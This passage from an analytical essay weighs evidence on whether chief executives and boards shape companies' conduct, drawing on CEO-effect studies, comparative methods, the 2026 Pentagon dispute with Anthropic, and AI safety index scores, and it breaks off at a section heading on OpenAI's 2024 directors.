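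Random numbers produce an apparent CEO effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of five random numbers is rarely zero, so some leaders look good and others look bad by chance. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, using 20,348 firm-years of data. After fitting an average for each company, the method fits another 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 averages. Pure noise should therefore produce a CEO effect of about 2,228 / 20,348, or 11%, and they found 11.0%.

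A standard correction for the number of fitted averages removes this false effect. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which is designed for data that group leaders by company and companies by industry. Their results show how much the method matters.

| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives entered last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Entered last, with the correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
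| Chief executives entered first | 52.8% | 18.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The third row is an extreme case of the ordering problem from the worked example. If the analysis enters chief executives first, it attributes every lasting difference between companies to them.

The correction deals with luck that is independent from one year to the next, but luck often lasts. A chief executive who arrives just before a five-year boom in demand will look talented for five years. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership was almost indistinguishable from chance, regardless of method.

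In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) designed a test of whether leaders matter that allows for good or bad luck that persists over time. They leave each company's results in their real order and shuffle the order of its leaders, keeping the length of each leader's term. The real order should fit the results better than most shuffled orders if leaders matter, but only about as well if the results just drift up and down. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. They found clear effects for sports coaches and national leaders, so the test can detect leadership in at least some settings.

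The test needs several leaders who served for different lengths of time. Berry and Fowler give the example of two leaders and three periods, where only two orders are possible, so the result can hardly be informative. If a company has had only one chief executive, only one order is possible.

### Managers who change employers

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, studied choices that executives control more directly than profit, such as how much a company borrows, invests and spends on acquisitions. They followed just over 500 top managers across about 600 large US companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least three years at two or more of these companies.

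The movers design studies managers who change companies. Researchers can't separate a manager's habits from her company's if she never leaves. If she moves and her second employer then starts to behave like her first, this suggests that she took a style with her. Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for each company's usual behavior, the year and financial conditions, then tested whether adding the managers' identities made their model fit the data better.

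Bertrand and Schoar found that knowing who the managers were explained more than four additional percentage points of the variation in company decisions on average, and about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. When a manager's first company carried 1% more debt than expected, the second carried about half a percent more. When Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had arrived at the second company three years early, the association almost vanished, so the changes generally came after the manager arrived.

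They avoided calling this a causal effect because companies do not hire executives at random. A board that has decided to buy competitors may look for someone who has done it before. In that case, the company would have made acquisitions under any suitable candidate. The timing test can't rule this out if the board waits for its new executive to arrive before buying.

Chance may be a problem here too. *Revisiting managerial “style”* (2023) reports mostly weaker results from an attempt to replicate a leading paper of this kind. When the researchers then randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, the results were generally as strong as those from the real assignments.

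### Why deaths tell us more than dismissals

The reason a leader was dismissed may also explain what happens next. Suppose a board removes a cautious chief executive and the company then releases its models faster. The board may have removed her because it wanted faster releases, in which case her successor's personality explains little. The same problem arises in national politics. Voters are more likely to remove a president during a recession, so a recovery under the next president might have happened anyway.

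The timing of a leader's fatal heart attack is close to random, since it doesn't normally depend on a company's strategy or a country's growth rate. Comparing the years before and after the death is therefore something like an experiment in which the leader changes and the rules stay the same. The comparison is imperfect because leaders who die in office tend to be old, a sudden death can itself cause disruption, and successors aren't chosen at random.

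Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, applied this reasoning to companies. They studied 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007, according to a summary by Small (2011), *Managers Who Lack Style*. When a chief executive left because of death, ill health or, in some analyses, ordinary retirement, the company's growth, investment, borrowing and profitability changed no more than usual.

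Company policy did change unusually sharply after other departures, including dismissals. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues read this as a sign that leaders' styles affect policy, but that boards anticipate the effect and choose a leader whose style suits the change they want. On this reading, the board changes the company's course through its choice of chief executive, so the change can't be attributed to the board or the leader alone.

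The result for deaths is hard to interpret because a board may replace a dead chief executive with someone very similar. Policy would then hardly change, even if chief executives matter a great deal. The equivalent in the Pentagon example is another co-founder taking over from Amodei.

### National leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005) stated this problem explicitly in *Do Leaders Matter?*, a study of national leaders. From records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they selected 57 who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations because these might have been responses to a country's troubles.

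For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction, since a death can remove either a good leader or a bad one. The average change was almost exactly zero, but the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal fluctuations would produce.

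Their model turns this figure into an estimate of how much leaders matter:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

J is the variance of the changes in growth divided by the variance expected if leaders had no effect, here 1.31. T is the number of years on each side of the death, here 5. σ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, here 6 percentage points. θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If successive leaders are unrelated (ρ = 0), θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is very large for economic growth. If each leader closely resembles the last, ρ is close to 1 and J stays close to 1 however large θ is, so the method can miss an important leader whose successor is similar.

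As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, and the unusual changes disappeared.

They then split the leaders by type of government. Deaths of autocrats changed growth substantially, but deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. This looks like the negative interaction in the worked example, where the leader mattered more under a weak board.

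Other researchers dispute this part. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a statistically significant effect. According to Berry and Fowler, the paper argues that growth varies more in autocracies for reasons largely unrelated to the leader. Berry and Fowler's own shuffling test gave stronger results for autocracies, as Jones and Olken's analysis had. On balance, this evidence slightly favors the idea that constraints reduce the influence of individuals, but 57 deaths is a small sample to divide into groups.

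### Chief executives in hospital

Deaths are rare, and they also bring in a new leader. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied hospital stays instead, which usually leave the same person in the job. The data covered 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. Denmark's patient registry records how long each person spends in hospital and why, and the researchers could match these records to companies.

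Bennedsen and his colleagues compared each company's performance in the year its chief executive was hospitalized with other years under the same chief executive. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, reported that a hospital stay of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7% in that year. Stays of ten days or more lowered the return on assets by one percentage point. Illness among other senior managers had a much smaller effect.

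One objection is that trouble at work might make chief executives ill, or keep them in hospital longer. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier version with a smaller sample, addressed this by predicting the length of each stay from the patient's diagnosis alone. Across the whole Danish population, some conditions lead to long stays much more often than others, whatever is happening at the patient's company. Longer predicted stays were still associated with lower profits.

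This is probably the most convincing evidence that chief executives matter to their companies. But it measures the effect of a chief executive's temporary absence, while the argument about AI companies is usually about whether leaders with different convictions would decide differently. A company could suffer badly while its chief executive is in hospital and still make the same decisions under any competent replacement.

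Share prices give some evidence on differences between individuals. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied how the market reacted when chief executives died. Some deaths lowered the company's value, while others, especially those of older chief executives, raised it. These reactions predicted later changes in operating performance. Shareholders apparently expected successors to perform noticeably differently, at least in making money.

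### Boards that chief executives help to choose

Boards are harder to study because directors seldom arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to the company. In 1998, the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explained why it is misleading to compare companies whose directors are mostly independent of management with companies whose directors are mostly insiders.

In their model, the existing directors and the chief executive bargain over who joins the board. A chief executive with an excellent record is hard to replace and can hold out for friendly directors, while one with a poor record has to accept independent ones. In Bertrand and Schoar's summary, good managers gain discretion, which lets them change how the company governs them. A board's independence therefore depends partly on the chief executive's past success.

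If star chief executives are more likely to obtain friendly boards, a useful independent board can look harmful. Suppose that an independent board always adds one percentage point to a company's return. Companies run by stars earn 12% with a friendly board and 13% with an independent one, while companies run by ordinary chief executives earn 6% and 7%. There are 50 chief executives of each kind, and 40 of the stars have friendly boards, compared with 10 of the others. Companies with friendly boards then earn 10.8% on average, and those with independent boards earn 8.2%. Someone comparing only these averages would conclude that independence lowers returns by 2.6 points, even though it raises every company's return by one point.

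The selection problem exaggerated the board's effect in the earlier example of committed founders who set up strong boards, but here it reverses the sign of the apparent effect. AI companies may well have both kinds of bias, since founders who care about safety design strict rules and successful chief executives can later loosen them. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman left the board soon after he returned, which is roughly what the model predicts for a chief executive who is hard to replace. A correlation between board independence and cautious conduct, whether positive or negative, would therefore be weak evidence by itself of how boards affect conduct.

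In a 2010 paper, Bennedsen and colleagues found that operating performance declined after the deaths of Danish chief executives, but not after the deaths of board members. This suggests that an individual director contributes less to running the business than a chief executive does. It doesn't measure the value of the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, because the remaining directors keep that power when one member dies.

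*When do leaders matter?* (2014) compares organizations in one industry that have different forms of ownership and governance. The chief executive's influence depended on the form, and was greatest where the governance structure gave weak or ambiguous guidance about the organization's purpose. A company with both a public mission and profit-seeking investors could easily fit that description, so mixed-purpose structures might make the chief executive more important.

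### Foundation owners and benefit corporations

The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI is unusual in the US, but in northern Europe foundations have long controlled large companies such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

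These findings support the idea that an owner without personal shareholders can be patient, but they are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes patience. Founders who give their shares to a foundation probably care more than most about the company's long-term survival, and their companies tend to be successful already. Low turnover among managers could also mean that foundations are slow to remove bad ones. Patience with money also differs from caution about harm to outsiders, since a foundation could own a company for a century without ever asking it to delay a product.

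Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has offered public benefit corporation status only since 2013, and most companies that use it are private and publish little about their finances. Any study would also face a severe selection problem. For now, the law on what the status permits is a better guide than any statistic.

### The romance of leadership

Besides the statistical studies of how much leaders matter, researchers have studied how much people believe they matter. In 1985 James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich introduced the phrase "romance of leadership" for a tendency to give leaders too much credit and too much blame.

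In their experiments, participants read short accounts of a company's performance and rated how much different causes contributed to it. They attributed more to the leader when the performance was extremely good or bad than when it was middling. They had no evidence that the leader had done more in the extreme cases.

Extreme results are poor evidence of leadership because luck contributes more to them than to ordinary results. Easterly and Pennings found that a country's average growth under a leader was "largely useless" for measuring the leader's contribution, and that many of the leaders with detectable effects were unexpected.

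The experiments show that people tend to attribute dramatic results to leadership whether or not it played a part, but they don't prove that leaders are unimportant. Quigley and Hambrick point out that American attention to chief executives grew over the same decades as the measured effect of chief executives, so some of the attention may have been deserved.

Observers will therefore probably overstate personal influence in famous cases at AI companies. Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's demands was public, costly and easy to describe as an act of conscience. A safety committee that quietly asks for more information and delays a model by a week gives observers no such story, even if such requests account for most of a company's caution.

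### From profit to caution, and from old companies to new ones

Most of these studies would leave out the companies this question is about. Fitza, and later Quigley and Graffin, dropped every company that had only one chief executive during the period, because their method can't separate that person's effect from the company's. The movers design excludes managers who have stayed at one company. Anthropic and Meta have each had one chief executive since they were founded, so neither would qualify. The figures come mainly from successors at established companies, whose predecessors had already hired the staff and settled how things were done.

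Leaders may have larger effects at AI companies. Bennedsen and colleagues found that a chief executive's illness did more damage in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on highly skilled staff. The leading AI companies are growing quickly and depend on scarce researchers, and a founder's control somewhat resembles a family's. Dessein and Santos argue on theoretical grounds in *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers direct their limited attention toward what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions in a complex environment. For example, an executive who understands safety research may notice a warning that one from sales would miss.

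On the other hand, AI companies compete hard and need enormous amounts of outside money, which limits everyone's discretion, even that of founders with voting power.

Caution also differs from profit because luck has a large effect on profits, while delaying a model is a decision. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, make this argument about corporate social responsibility, meaning the things companies do for employees, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. Using two large sets of ratings, they found that chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation. The figure was similar when they looked only at changes of chief executive that had nothing to do with the company's conduct. Of the large studies, this is probably the closest to the question of safety decisions.

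The 30% partly reflects the method, which Hambrick and Quigley (2014) developed and which gives larger CEO effects than older methods. It compares each leader with the situation she inherited. Wernicke and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 5, 10 and 12 under three successive chief executives. The older methods compare the second executive's score with the average of all three, 9, and credit her with 1 point. The newer method compares her score with her predecessor's and credits her with 5. This is fairer to someone who turned a company around, but it also credits her with any improvement already under way. The study also measures the outcome with a rating, which a company can improve with a policy document that changes little.

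Some evidence suggests that caution about money is a lasting personal trait. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who had started their careers in a recession borrowed less and spent less on investment and research. People don't choose when to start their careers based on how a future employer will behave, so selection is a less likely explanation for this association, although boards may still pick such people when they want restraint. But financial caution can conflict with caution about harm, because an executive who hates debt may be the most eager to release a model that brings in revenue.

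We can reasonably expect at first that replacing an AI company's leader with a very different person would noticeably change its safety decisions, and that replacing them with a close colleague might change little. The evidence doesn't justify expecting boards to have a smaller effect than leaders. Random deaths and illnesses have helped researchers measure the effect of chief executives, but researchers have had nothing as good for measuring the effect of a board's powers. Expectations about boards should therefore be less certain, since their effect could be either larger or smaller than expected.

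## Comparing AI companies with one another

Research on ordinary companies gives only a rough idea of what to expect at AI companies, so it makes sense to compare AI companies with each other. When one refuses a contract that its competitors accept, people look for what else sets it apart. The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked out the logic of such comparisons in the nineteenth century.

### Mill's methods

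The method of agreement starts with several cases with the same outcome. An investigator lists the possible causes, crosses out any that were absent from at least one case, and attributes the outcome to whatever remains. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, four students arrive at the nurse's office. They ate different lunches, but all four had coleslaw, so the investigator suspects the coleslaw.

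In the method of difference, an investigator compares two cases that have different outcomes but are alike in every relevant way except one, and attributes the outcomes to that difference. Suspicion of the coleslaw would be much stronger if a fifth student ate the same lunch as the first but without the coleslaw, and felt fine.

A researcher using the method of agreement would take the AI companies that have delayed a model and look for something they share, such as an independent board. The method of difference would require two companies with similar leaders, competitors and models, where only one has an independent board and only that one has delayed a model.

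Both methods rest on strong assumptions. Lieberson, who also measured the influence of chief executives in 1972, lists four in *Small N's and big conclusions*: causes determine outcomes rather than just making them more likely, the data contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes don't interact. The investigator must also have listed every factor that matters. If all four students had also shared a bus with a sick classmate and nobody asked about it, the investigator would still blame the coleslaw.

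The invented companies from the worked example show how misleading a comparison can be when these assumptions fail. Two of them have committed leaders, but one has a strong board and an 80% chance of delaying, while the other has a weak board and a 60% chance. The strong board makes a delay more likely, yet the chance that only the first company delays is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. In 56% of cases both companies make the same decision, and an investigator would conclude that boards don't matter. In the remaining 12%, only the company with the weak board delays, which makes strong boards look harmful.

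If one company delays because of its leader and another because of its board, the method of agreement eliminates both true causes because the companies share neither. Comparisons can also miss interactions between causes. A researcher who compared two companies with uncommitted leaders would probably conclude that benefit-corporation status makes no difference, even if it matters a lot under a committed leader.

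Sekhon argues in *Quality Meets Quantity* that researchers should instead compare conditional probabilities, meaning how often the outcome occurs with the factor and how often without it. This is surely right, but estimating those frequencies takes many more cases than the AI industry has.

### What a few cases can rule out

Defenders of small comparisons reply that a few cases can refute a claim even if they can't prove one. A single case of the outcome without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary, and a single case of the condition without the outcome shows that it isn't sufficient.

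Comparing a few cases can also improve the questions researchers ask. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) points out that scholars often return to a few cases to check their concepts and measurements, even when they have large data sets. Its example is research on whether democracies go to war with each other less often, which began with statistics and then turned to case studies. A close look at AI companies might show that "refused a military contract" means quite different things at different companies.

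I think this defense is correct but narrower than it sounds. A counterexample refutes only a claim that allows no exceptions, and hardly anyone believes that good governance guarantees caution. A single counterexample cannot refute the more plausible claim that good governance makes caution more likely.

### Thirty-two combinations and six companies

Suppose five yes-or-no factors might affect a safety decision: a committed leader, a strong board, staff who would resign, dependence on government customers, and pressure from investors. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Even if each of six companies has a different combination, 26 combinations have no data. Each of those could lead to either a delay or a release, so 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different rules for predicting the decision would fit all six companies.

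The method of difference needs only one well-matched pair, and six companies make 15 pairs. If each factor were decided by a coin toss, two or three of those pairs would differ in exactly one of the five factors. But because of the selection problem, real companies are likely to differ in several at once.

According to notes on adambrown.info, the political scientist Arend Lijphart thought researchers could solve the problem of "many variables, small N" either by finding more cases or by choosing very similar cases, which reduces the number of variables. Neither is easy with AI companies, because adding cases would mean including companies whose models are too weak to raise the same questions, and no two leading companies are very similar.

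The small number of companies also limits two newer methods. Qualitative comparative analysis, developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, codes each case on each condition and makes a table with one row per combination of conditions. It then simplifies the table logically to find which combinations always occur with the outcome. This allows for interactions and for several routes to one result, which deals with two of Lieberson's objections. Ragin's *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* is about samples too large for in-depth knowledge of every case and too small for ordinary statistics. With six companies, the researcher would have to leave at least 26 of the 32 rows blank or fill them by assumption.

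Synthetic control is a method for studying a change at one company, such as a new charter. The researcher builds a weighted mix of other companies whose conduct matched that company's before the change, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. This requires an outcome measured many times in the same way, and safety decisions are too rare and too varied for that. To check whether a result could be due to chance, researchers usually repeat the analysis for each comparison company as if it had made the change. With five comparison companies, even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in six.

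### The Pentagon dispute

The 2026 dispute over military use of AI comes closer than most events to the kind of comparison Mill had in mind, because several companies faced the same customer at about the same time. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After Amodei refused to give way in February, Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The designation was meant to stop all military suppliers from contracting with the company, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

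The other three went ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI made a deal to deploy its models on the military's classified network. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's network. He also promised AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Meta wasn't among the four, but it had opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors in 2024.

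Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her description of the government's position as "Orwellian".
- On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in a separate case, though it agreed that a final decision should come quickly, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). That case concerns a designation under a different statute.
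- On 27 August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Observers expected the government to appeal.

Winning in California did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. MeriTalk reports that Lin's August ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

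"Refused" and "accepted" are also rather crude labels for what the companies did, and coding Anthropic as cautious and OpenAI as incautious leaves out much of the detail. OpenAI also negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints, and the Future of Life Institute cites an NBC News report that OpenAI later altered its deal while critics warned about surveillance. Anthropic objected to two uses, not to military work in general. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

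### Does company design explain the split?

Even with crude labels, the comparison shows that being a public benefit corporation does not guarantee a refusal, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have that status. A company can also turn down military work without it. In 2018 Google, part of an ordinary for-profit company, decided to stop working on a Pentagon drone project after its staff protested.

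In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professor Ofer Eldar and the business scholar Mark Ørberg make a subtler version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. They argue that the two companies share a legal form but have different designs. Anthropic's trust governs the company and takes no profit from it, so the company has to justify each contract by its mission of building safe AI. OpenAI's foundation owns part of the business and spends its income on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. OpenAI's executives can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a way to pay for good works. Eldar and Ørberg compare this arrangement with the Danish foundations that own Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk.

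The table compares the four companies that received awards on a few factors that could plausibly matter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Body with no stake in profits elects most directors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clearance for confidential military work before the dispute | Yes | No | No | No |
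| Gave up the contract over its limits | Yes | No | No | No |

The third row fits Eldar and Ørberg's theory perfectly, but so does the fourth, which has nothing to do with governance. Anything else that is true only of Anthropic would fit equally well, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Dates provide a better test. According to news reports that the Future of Life Institute cites, OpenAI changed its policy to allow military uses in January 2024, formed a partnership with the weapons company Anduril that December, and won its Pentagon contract in June 2025. OpenAI did all of this under the design that Eldar and Ørberg consider more protective, which it kept until its restructuring in October 2025. The new design can't have caused OpenAI's interest in defense work, though it may have affected the terms OpenAI accepted in 2026.

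OpenAI's rules are also less permissive than the theory suggests. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, its directors may not consider profit when deciding safety and security issues. If military use counts as such an issue, the directors should have ignored the revenue for charity. Eldar and Ørberg could fairly answer that there are few clear rules for applying the mission, so the directors can still call a contract beneficial.

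Anthropic's structure also doesn't seem to have required a refusal. Its directors could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and cited national security as a public benefit, and they had accepted the 2025 award under much the same structure. At most, the structure made refusing easier for people who already wanted to. If so, rules and people interacted, and conviction would explain at least part of the refusal.

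The founders' beliefs are the obvious rival explanation. They fit what Amodei said and would also explain why Anthropic has the trust. To separate the effect of the trust from that of the founders' beliefs, we would need to see someone else run Anthropic under the trust, or Amodei run a company without it.

A reputation for restraint may attract some customers to Anthropic, but the designation threatened its sales to every company that also supplies the military. The Pentagon had announced that threat before Amodei refused, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply protecting its revenue, unless its executives expected to win in court or thought the Pentagon was bluffing.

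Pressure from staff is another plausible explanation, but it isn't sufficient. The institute's reviewers mention that Google DeepMind employees objected to military contracts, but the objections didn't stop Google. Eight years earlier, Google had backed down after similar protests, so either staff had lost influence or something else had changed. Anthropic's researchers may have more leverage than Google's because the company depends on them more.

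Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance for confidential military use, according to DW. The Pentagon was asking it to loosen limits on a system that the military already relied on, so Anthropic might reasonably have expected the Pentagon to compromise. OpenAI negotiated after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The two companies therefore faced different choices, and they might have decided differently even with identical leaders and rules.

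### Scoring the written policies

Several groups have tried to compare companies using systematic scores rather than single episodes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. It scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A vague phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

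The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One of the four equally weighted parts covers governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them, how the board oversees risk, and how much the company discloses. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. OpenAI did far better on having a board committee for risk (90% against 25%), while Anthropic gained from its trust and from naming an executive responsible for the policy. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came second with 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write G42's policy. A policy is likely to score well with people who advised on it, whether or not the company behaves any better.

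These scores rate companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of xAI, which had committed in its policy to sharing test results but then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company with careful habits and a thin policy would get a score that understates its practices.

### Scoring conduct

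The AI Safety Index is broader. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

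Two of the domains are supposed to reflect what companies do rather than what they promise. "Risk assessment" covers the testing they carry out. "Current harms" covers their models' safety benchmark results, as well as real incidents, privacy and military use. The table shows the scores for these domains beside the two governance scores.

| Company | Governance in written policy, 2025 | Governance grade, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Current harms, 2026 |
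|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | 16% | F | D- | F |

Companies with better governance grades tend to have better grades for harms. Across the nine companies in the index, the correlation is about 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. There are exceptions, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, which got an F for governance but a C- for harms, well ahead of Meta. The written policies are a weaker guide. Of the five companies whose policies were scored, Google DeepMind had the worst governance score but did as well as Anthropic and OpenAI on risk assessment.

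I would not read much into the 0.77. The selection problem alone could account for it. The same expert panel also gave both sets of grades, knowing which company it was grading, so a good impression in one domain could easily carry over to another.

Only one of the four indicators behind the "governance" grade concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. The other three concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who raise concerns. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, so it is impossible to tell how much boards and trusts contributed to Anthropic's B.

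"Current harms" is also an imperfect measure of caution. A good benchmark result may come from technical skill rather than caution, and none of the indicators records whether a company held back a model it could have sold. The index includes almost nothing about the kind of safety decisions that matter here.

The index measures behavior more on some indicators than on others. On whistleblowing, the institute collected evidence on both policies and track records, which often conflict. It gave Meta's policy 4.7 out of 10, not far below Anthropic's 5.7, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Other indicators rely more on documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures,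 and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. When the institute found no information about some part of a whistleblowing policy, it gave that part zero, so the score doesn't show whether the company lacks that provision or just hasn't disclosed it.

In one finding that bears on conduct, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The four have very different governance, and they include the company with the best governance grade. So even the highest-graded governance was not enough to preserve a promise to pause, though it might have made the retreat slower or smaller.

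### Companies that copy one another

All these comparisons treat the companies as separate cases, but they are not. All 12 companies in the 2025 evaluation had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the policies share, including testing schedules and oversight arrangements, though it also stresses their differences. Employees also take ideas with them when they move between the companies.

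Some companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company had developed equally dangerous models without them, and that Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies had similar provisions. Recent calls for a pause also depend on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI support the option of slowing down, but only if other leading developers stop at the same time.

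Six companies that tend to act alike provide less information than six that act independently. If the correlation between the conduct of any two were 0.5, the six would provide as much information about the average company as about 1.7 independent companies (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)).

Imitation can also hide the effect of a rule. Suppose a strong board makes one company test its models for six extra weeks, and a competitor with a weak board adds three weeks to keep up. The two companies then differ by only three weeks, half the board's real effect. If the competitor added all six weeks, the board would seem to have no effect.

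In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal probably made the two companies' decisions differ more. It left the military looking for another supplier, which made a deal with OpenAI more valuable to both sides. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI would have had less to gain by signing, and the two companies might have looked much more alike.

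## Following a company when its rules or its people change

Comparing a company with its own past removes many of the differences that confound comparisons between companies, though it has some problems of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their founders, staff, customers and rules. OpenAI in 2024 differed much less from OpenAI in 2023, with the same charter and chief executive but mostly new directors.

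### The before-and-after design

In a before-and-after design, a researcher finds a date when a company's people changed but its rules didn't, or the reverse, and compares its safety decisions before and after. Suppose a company has been testing its models for 12 weeks before release. It then gets a new board but keeps the same charter, and testing drops to 7 weeks. Since the charter didn't change, it can't explain the drop by itself, so the researcher would suspect that the new directors caused it.

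But other things may have changed too. Testing may have been getting shorter for years as the company automated more of it, and would have kept getting shorter under any board. Or a competitor may have released a better model that month, which would have made the old directors hurry as well. The effect of a new law can also be mistaken for the effect of new directors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. If a company appointed cautious directors in late 2025 and published a framework soon afterwards, it might have done so because of the law, whoever its directors were.

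The turnover of directors, like the dismissal of a chief executive, has a cause, and that cause may also have affected testing directly. For example, investors who wanted faster releases may have both forced out the old directors and pushed the company to shorten its testing.

### Adding a second company

Comparing the company with one that kept its board can help account for trends, competitors and laws, which should affect both companies. This method is called difference in differences. The table gives invented figures for weeks of testing before a release.

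| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which got a new board | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Company B, which kept its board | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The estimated effect of the new board is (7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3 weeks. Company A cut five weeks, but it would probably have cut two of them anyway, as B did.

This assumes that the two companies would have changed by the same amount if A had kept its board. Nobody can check that directly, but earlier figures help. If A had already gone from 14 weeks to 12 in the period before the new directors arrived, while B stayed at 10, that trend would account for two of the three weeks.

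B must also be unaffected by what happens at A. Suppose B cut one of its two weeks only because A had started releasing faster. Then the pressure common to both companies accounted for only one week, and the new board's real effect was −4 weeks.

With only two companies, it is also hard to tell how much of the estimate could be chance. If the gap between their testing times often grows by three weeks anyway, an estimate of −3 means little. AI companies don't publish testing times in any consistent form, so studies of the real cases have to rely on cruder signs, such as who left and which commitments were removed from a policy document.

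### OpenAI's new directors in 2024

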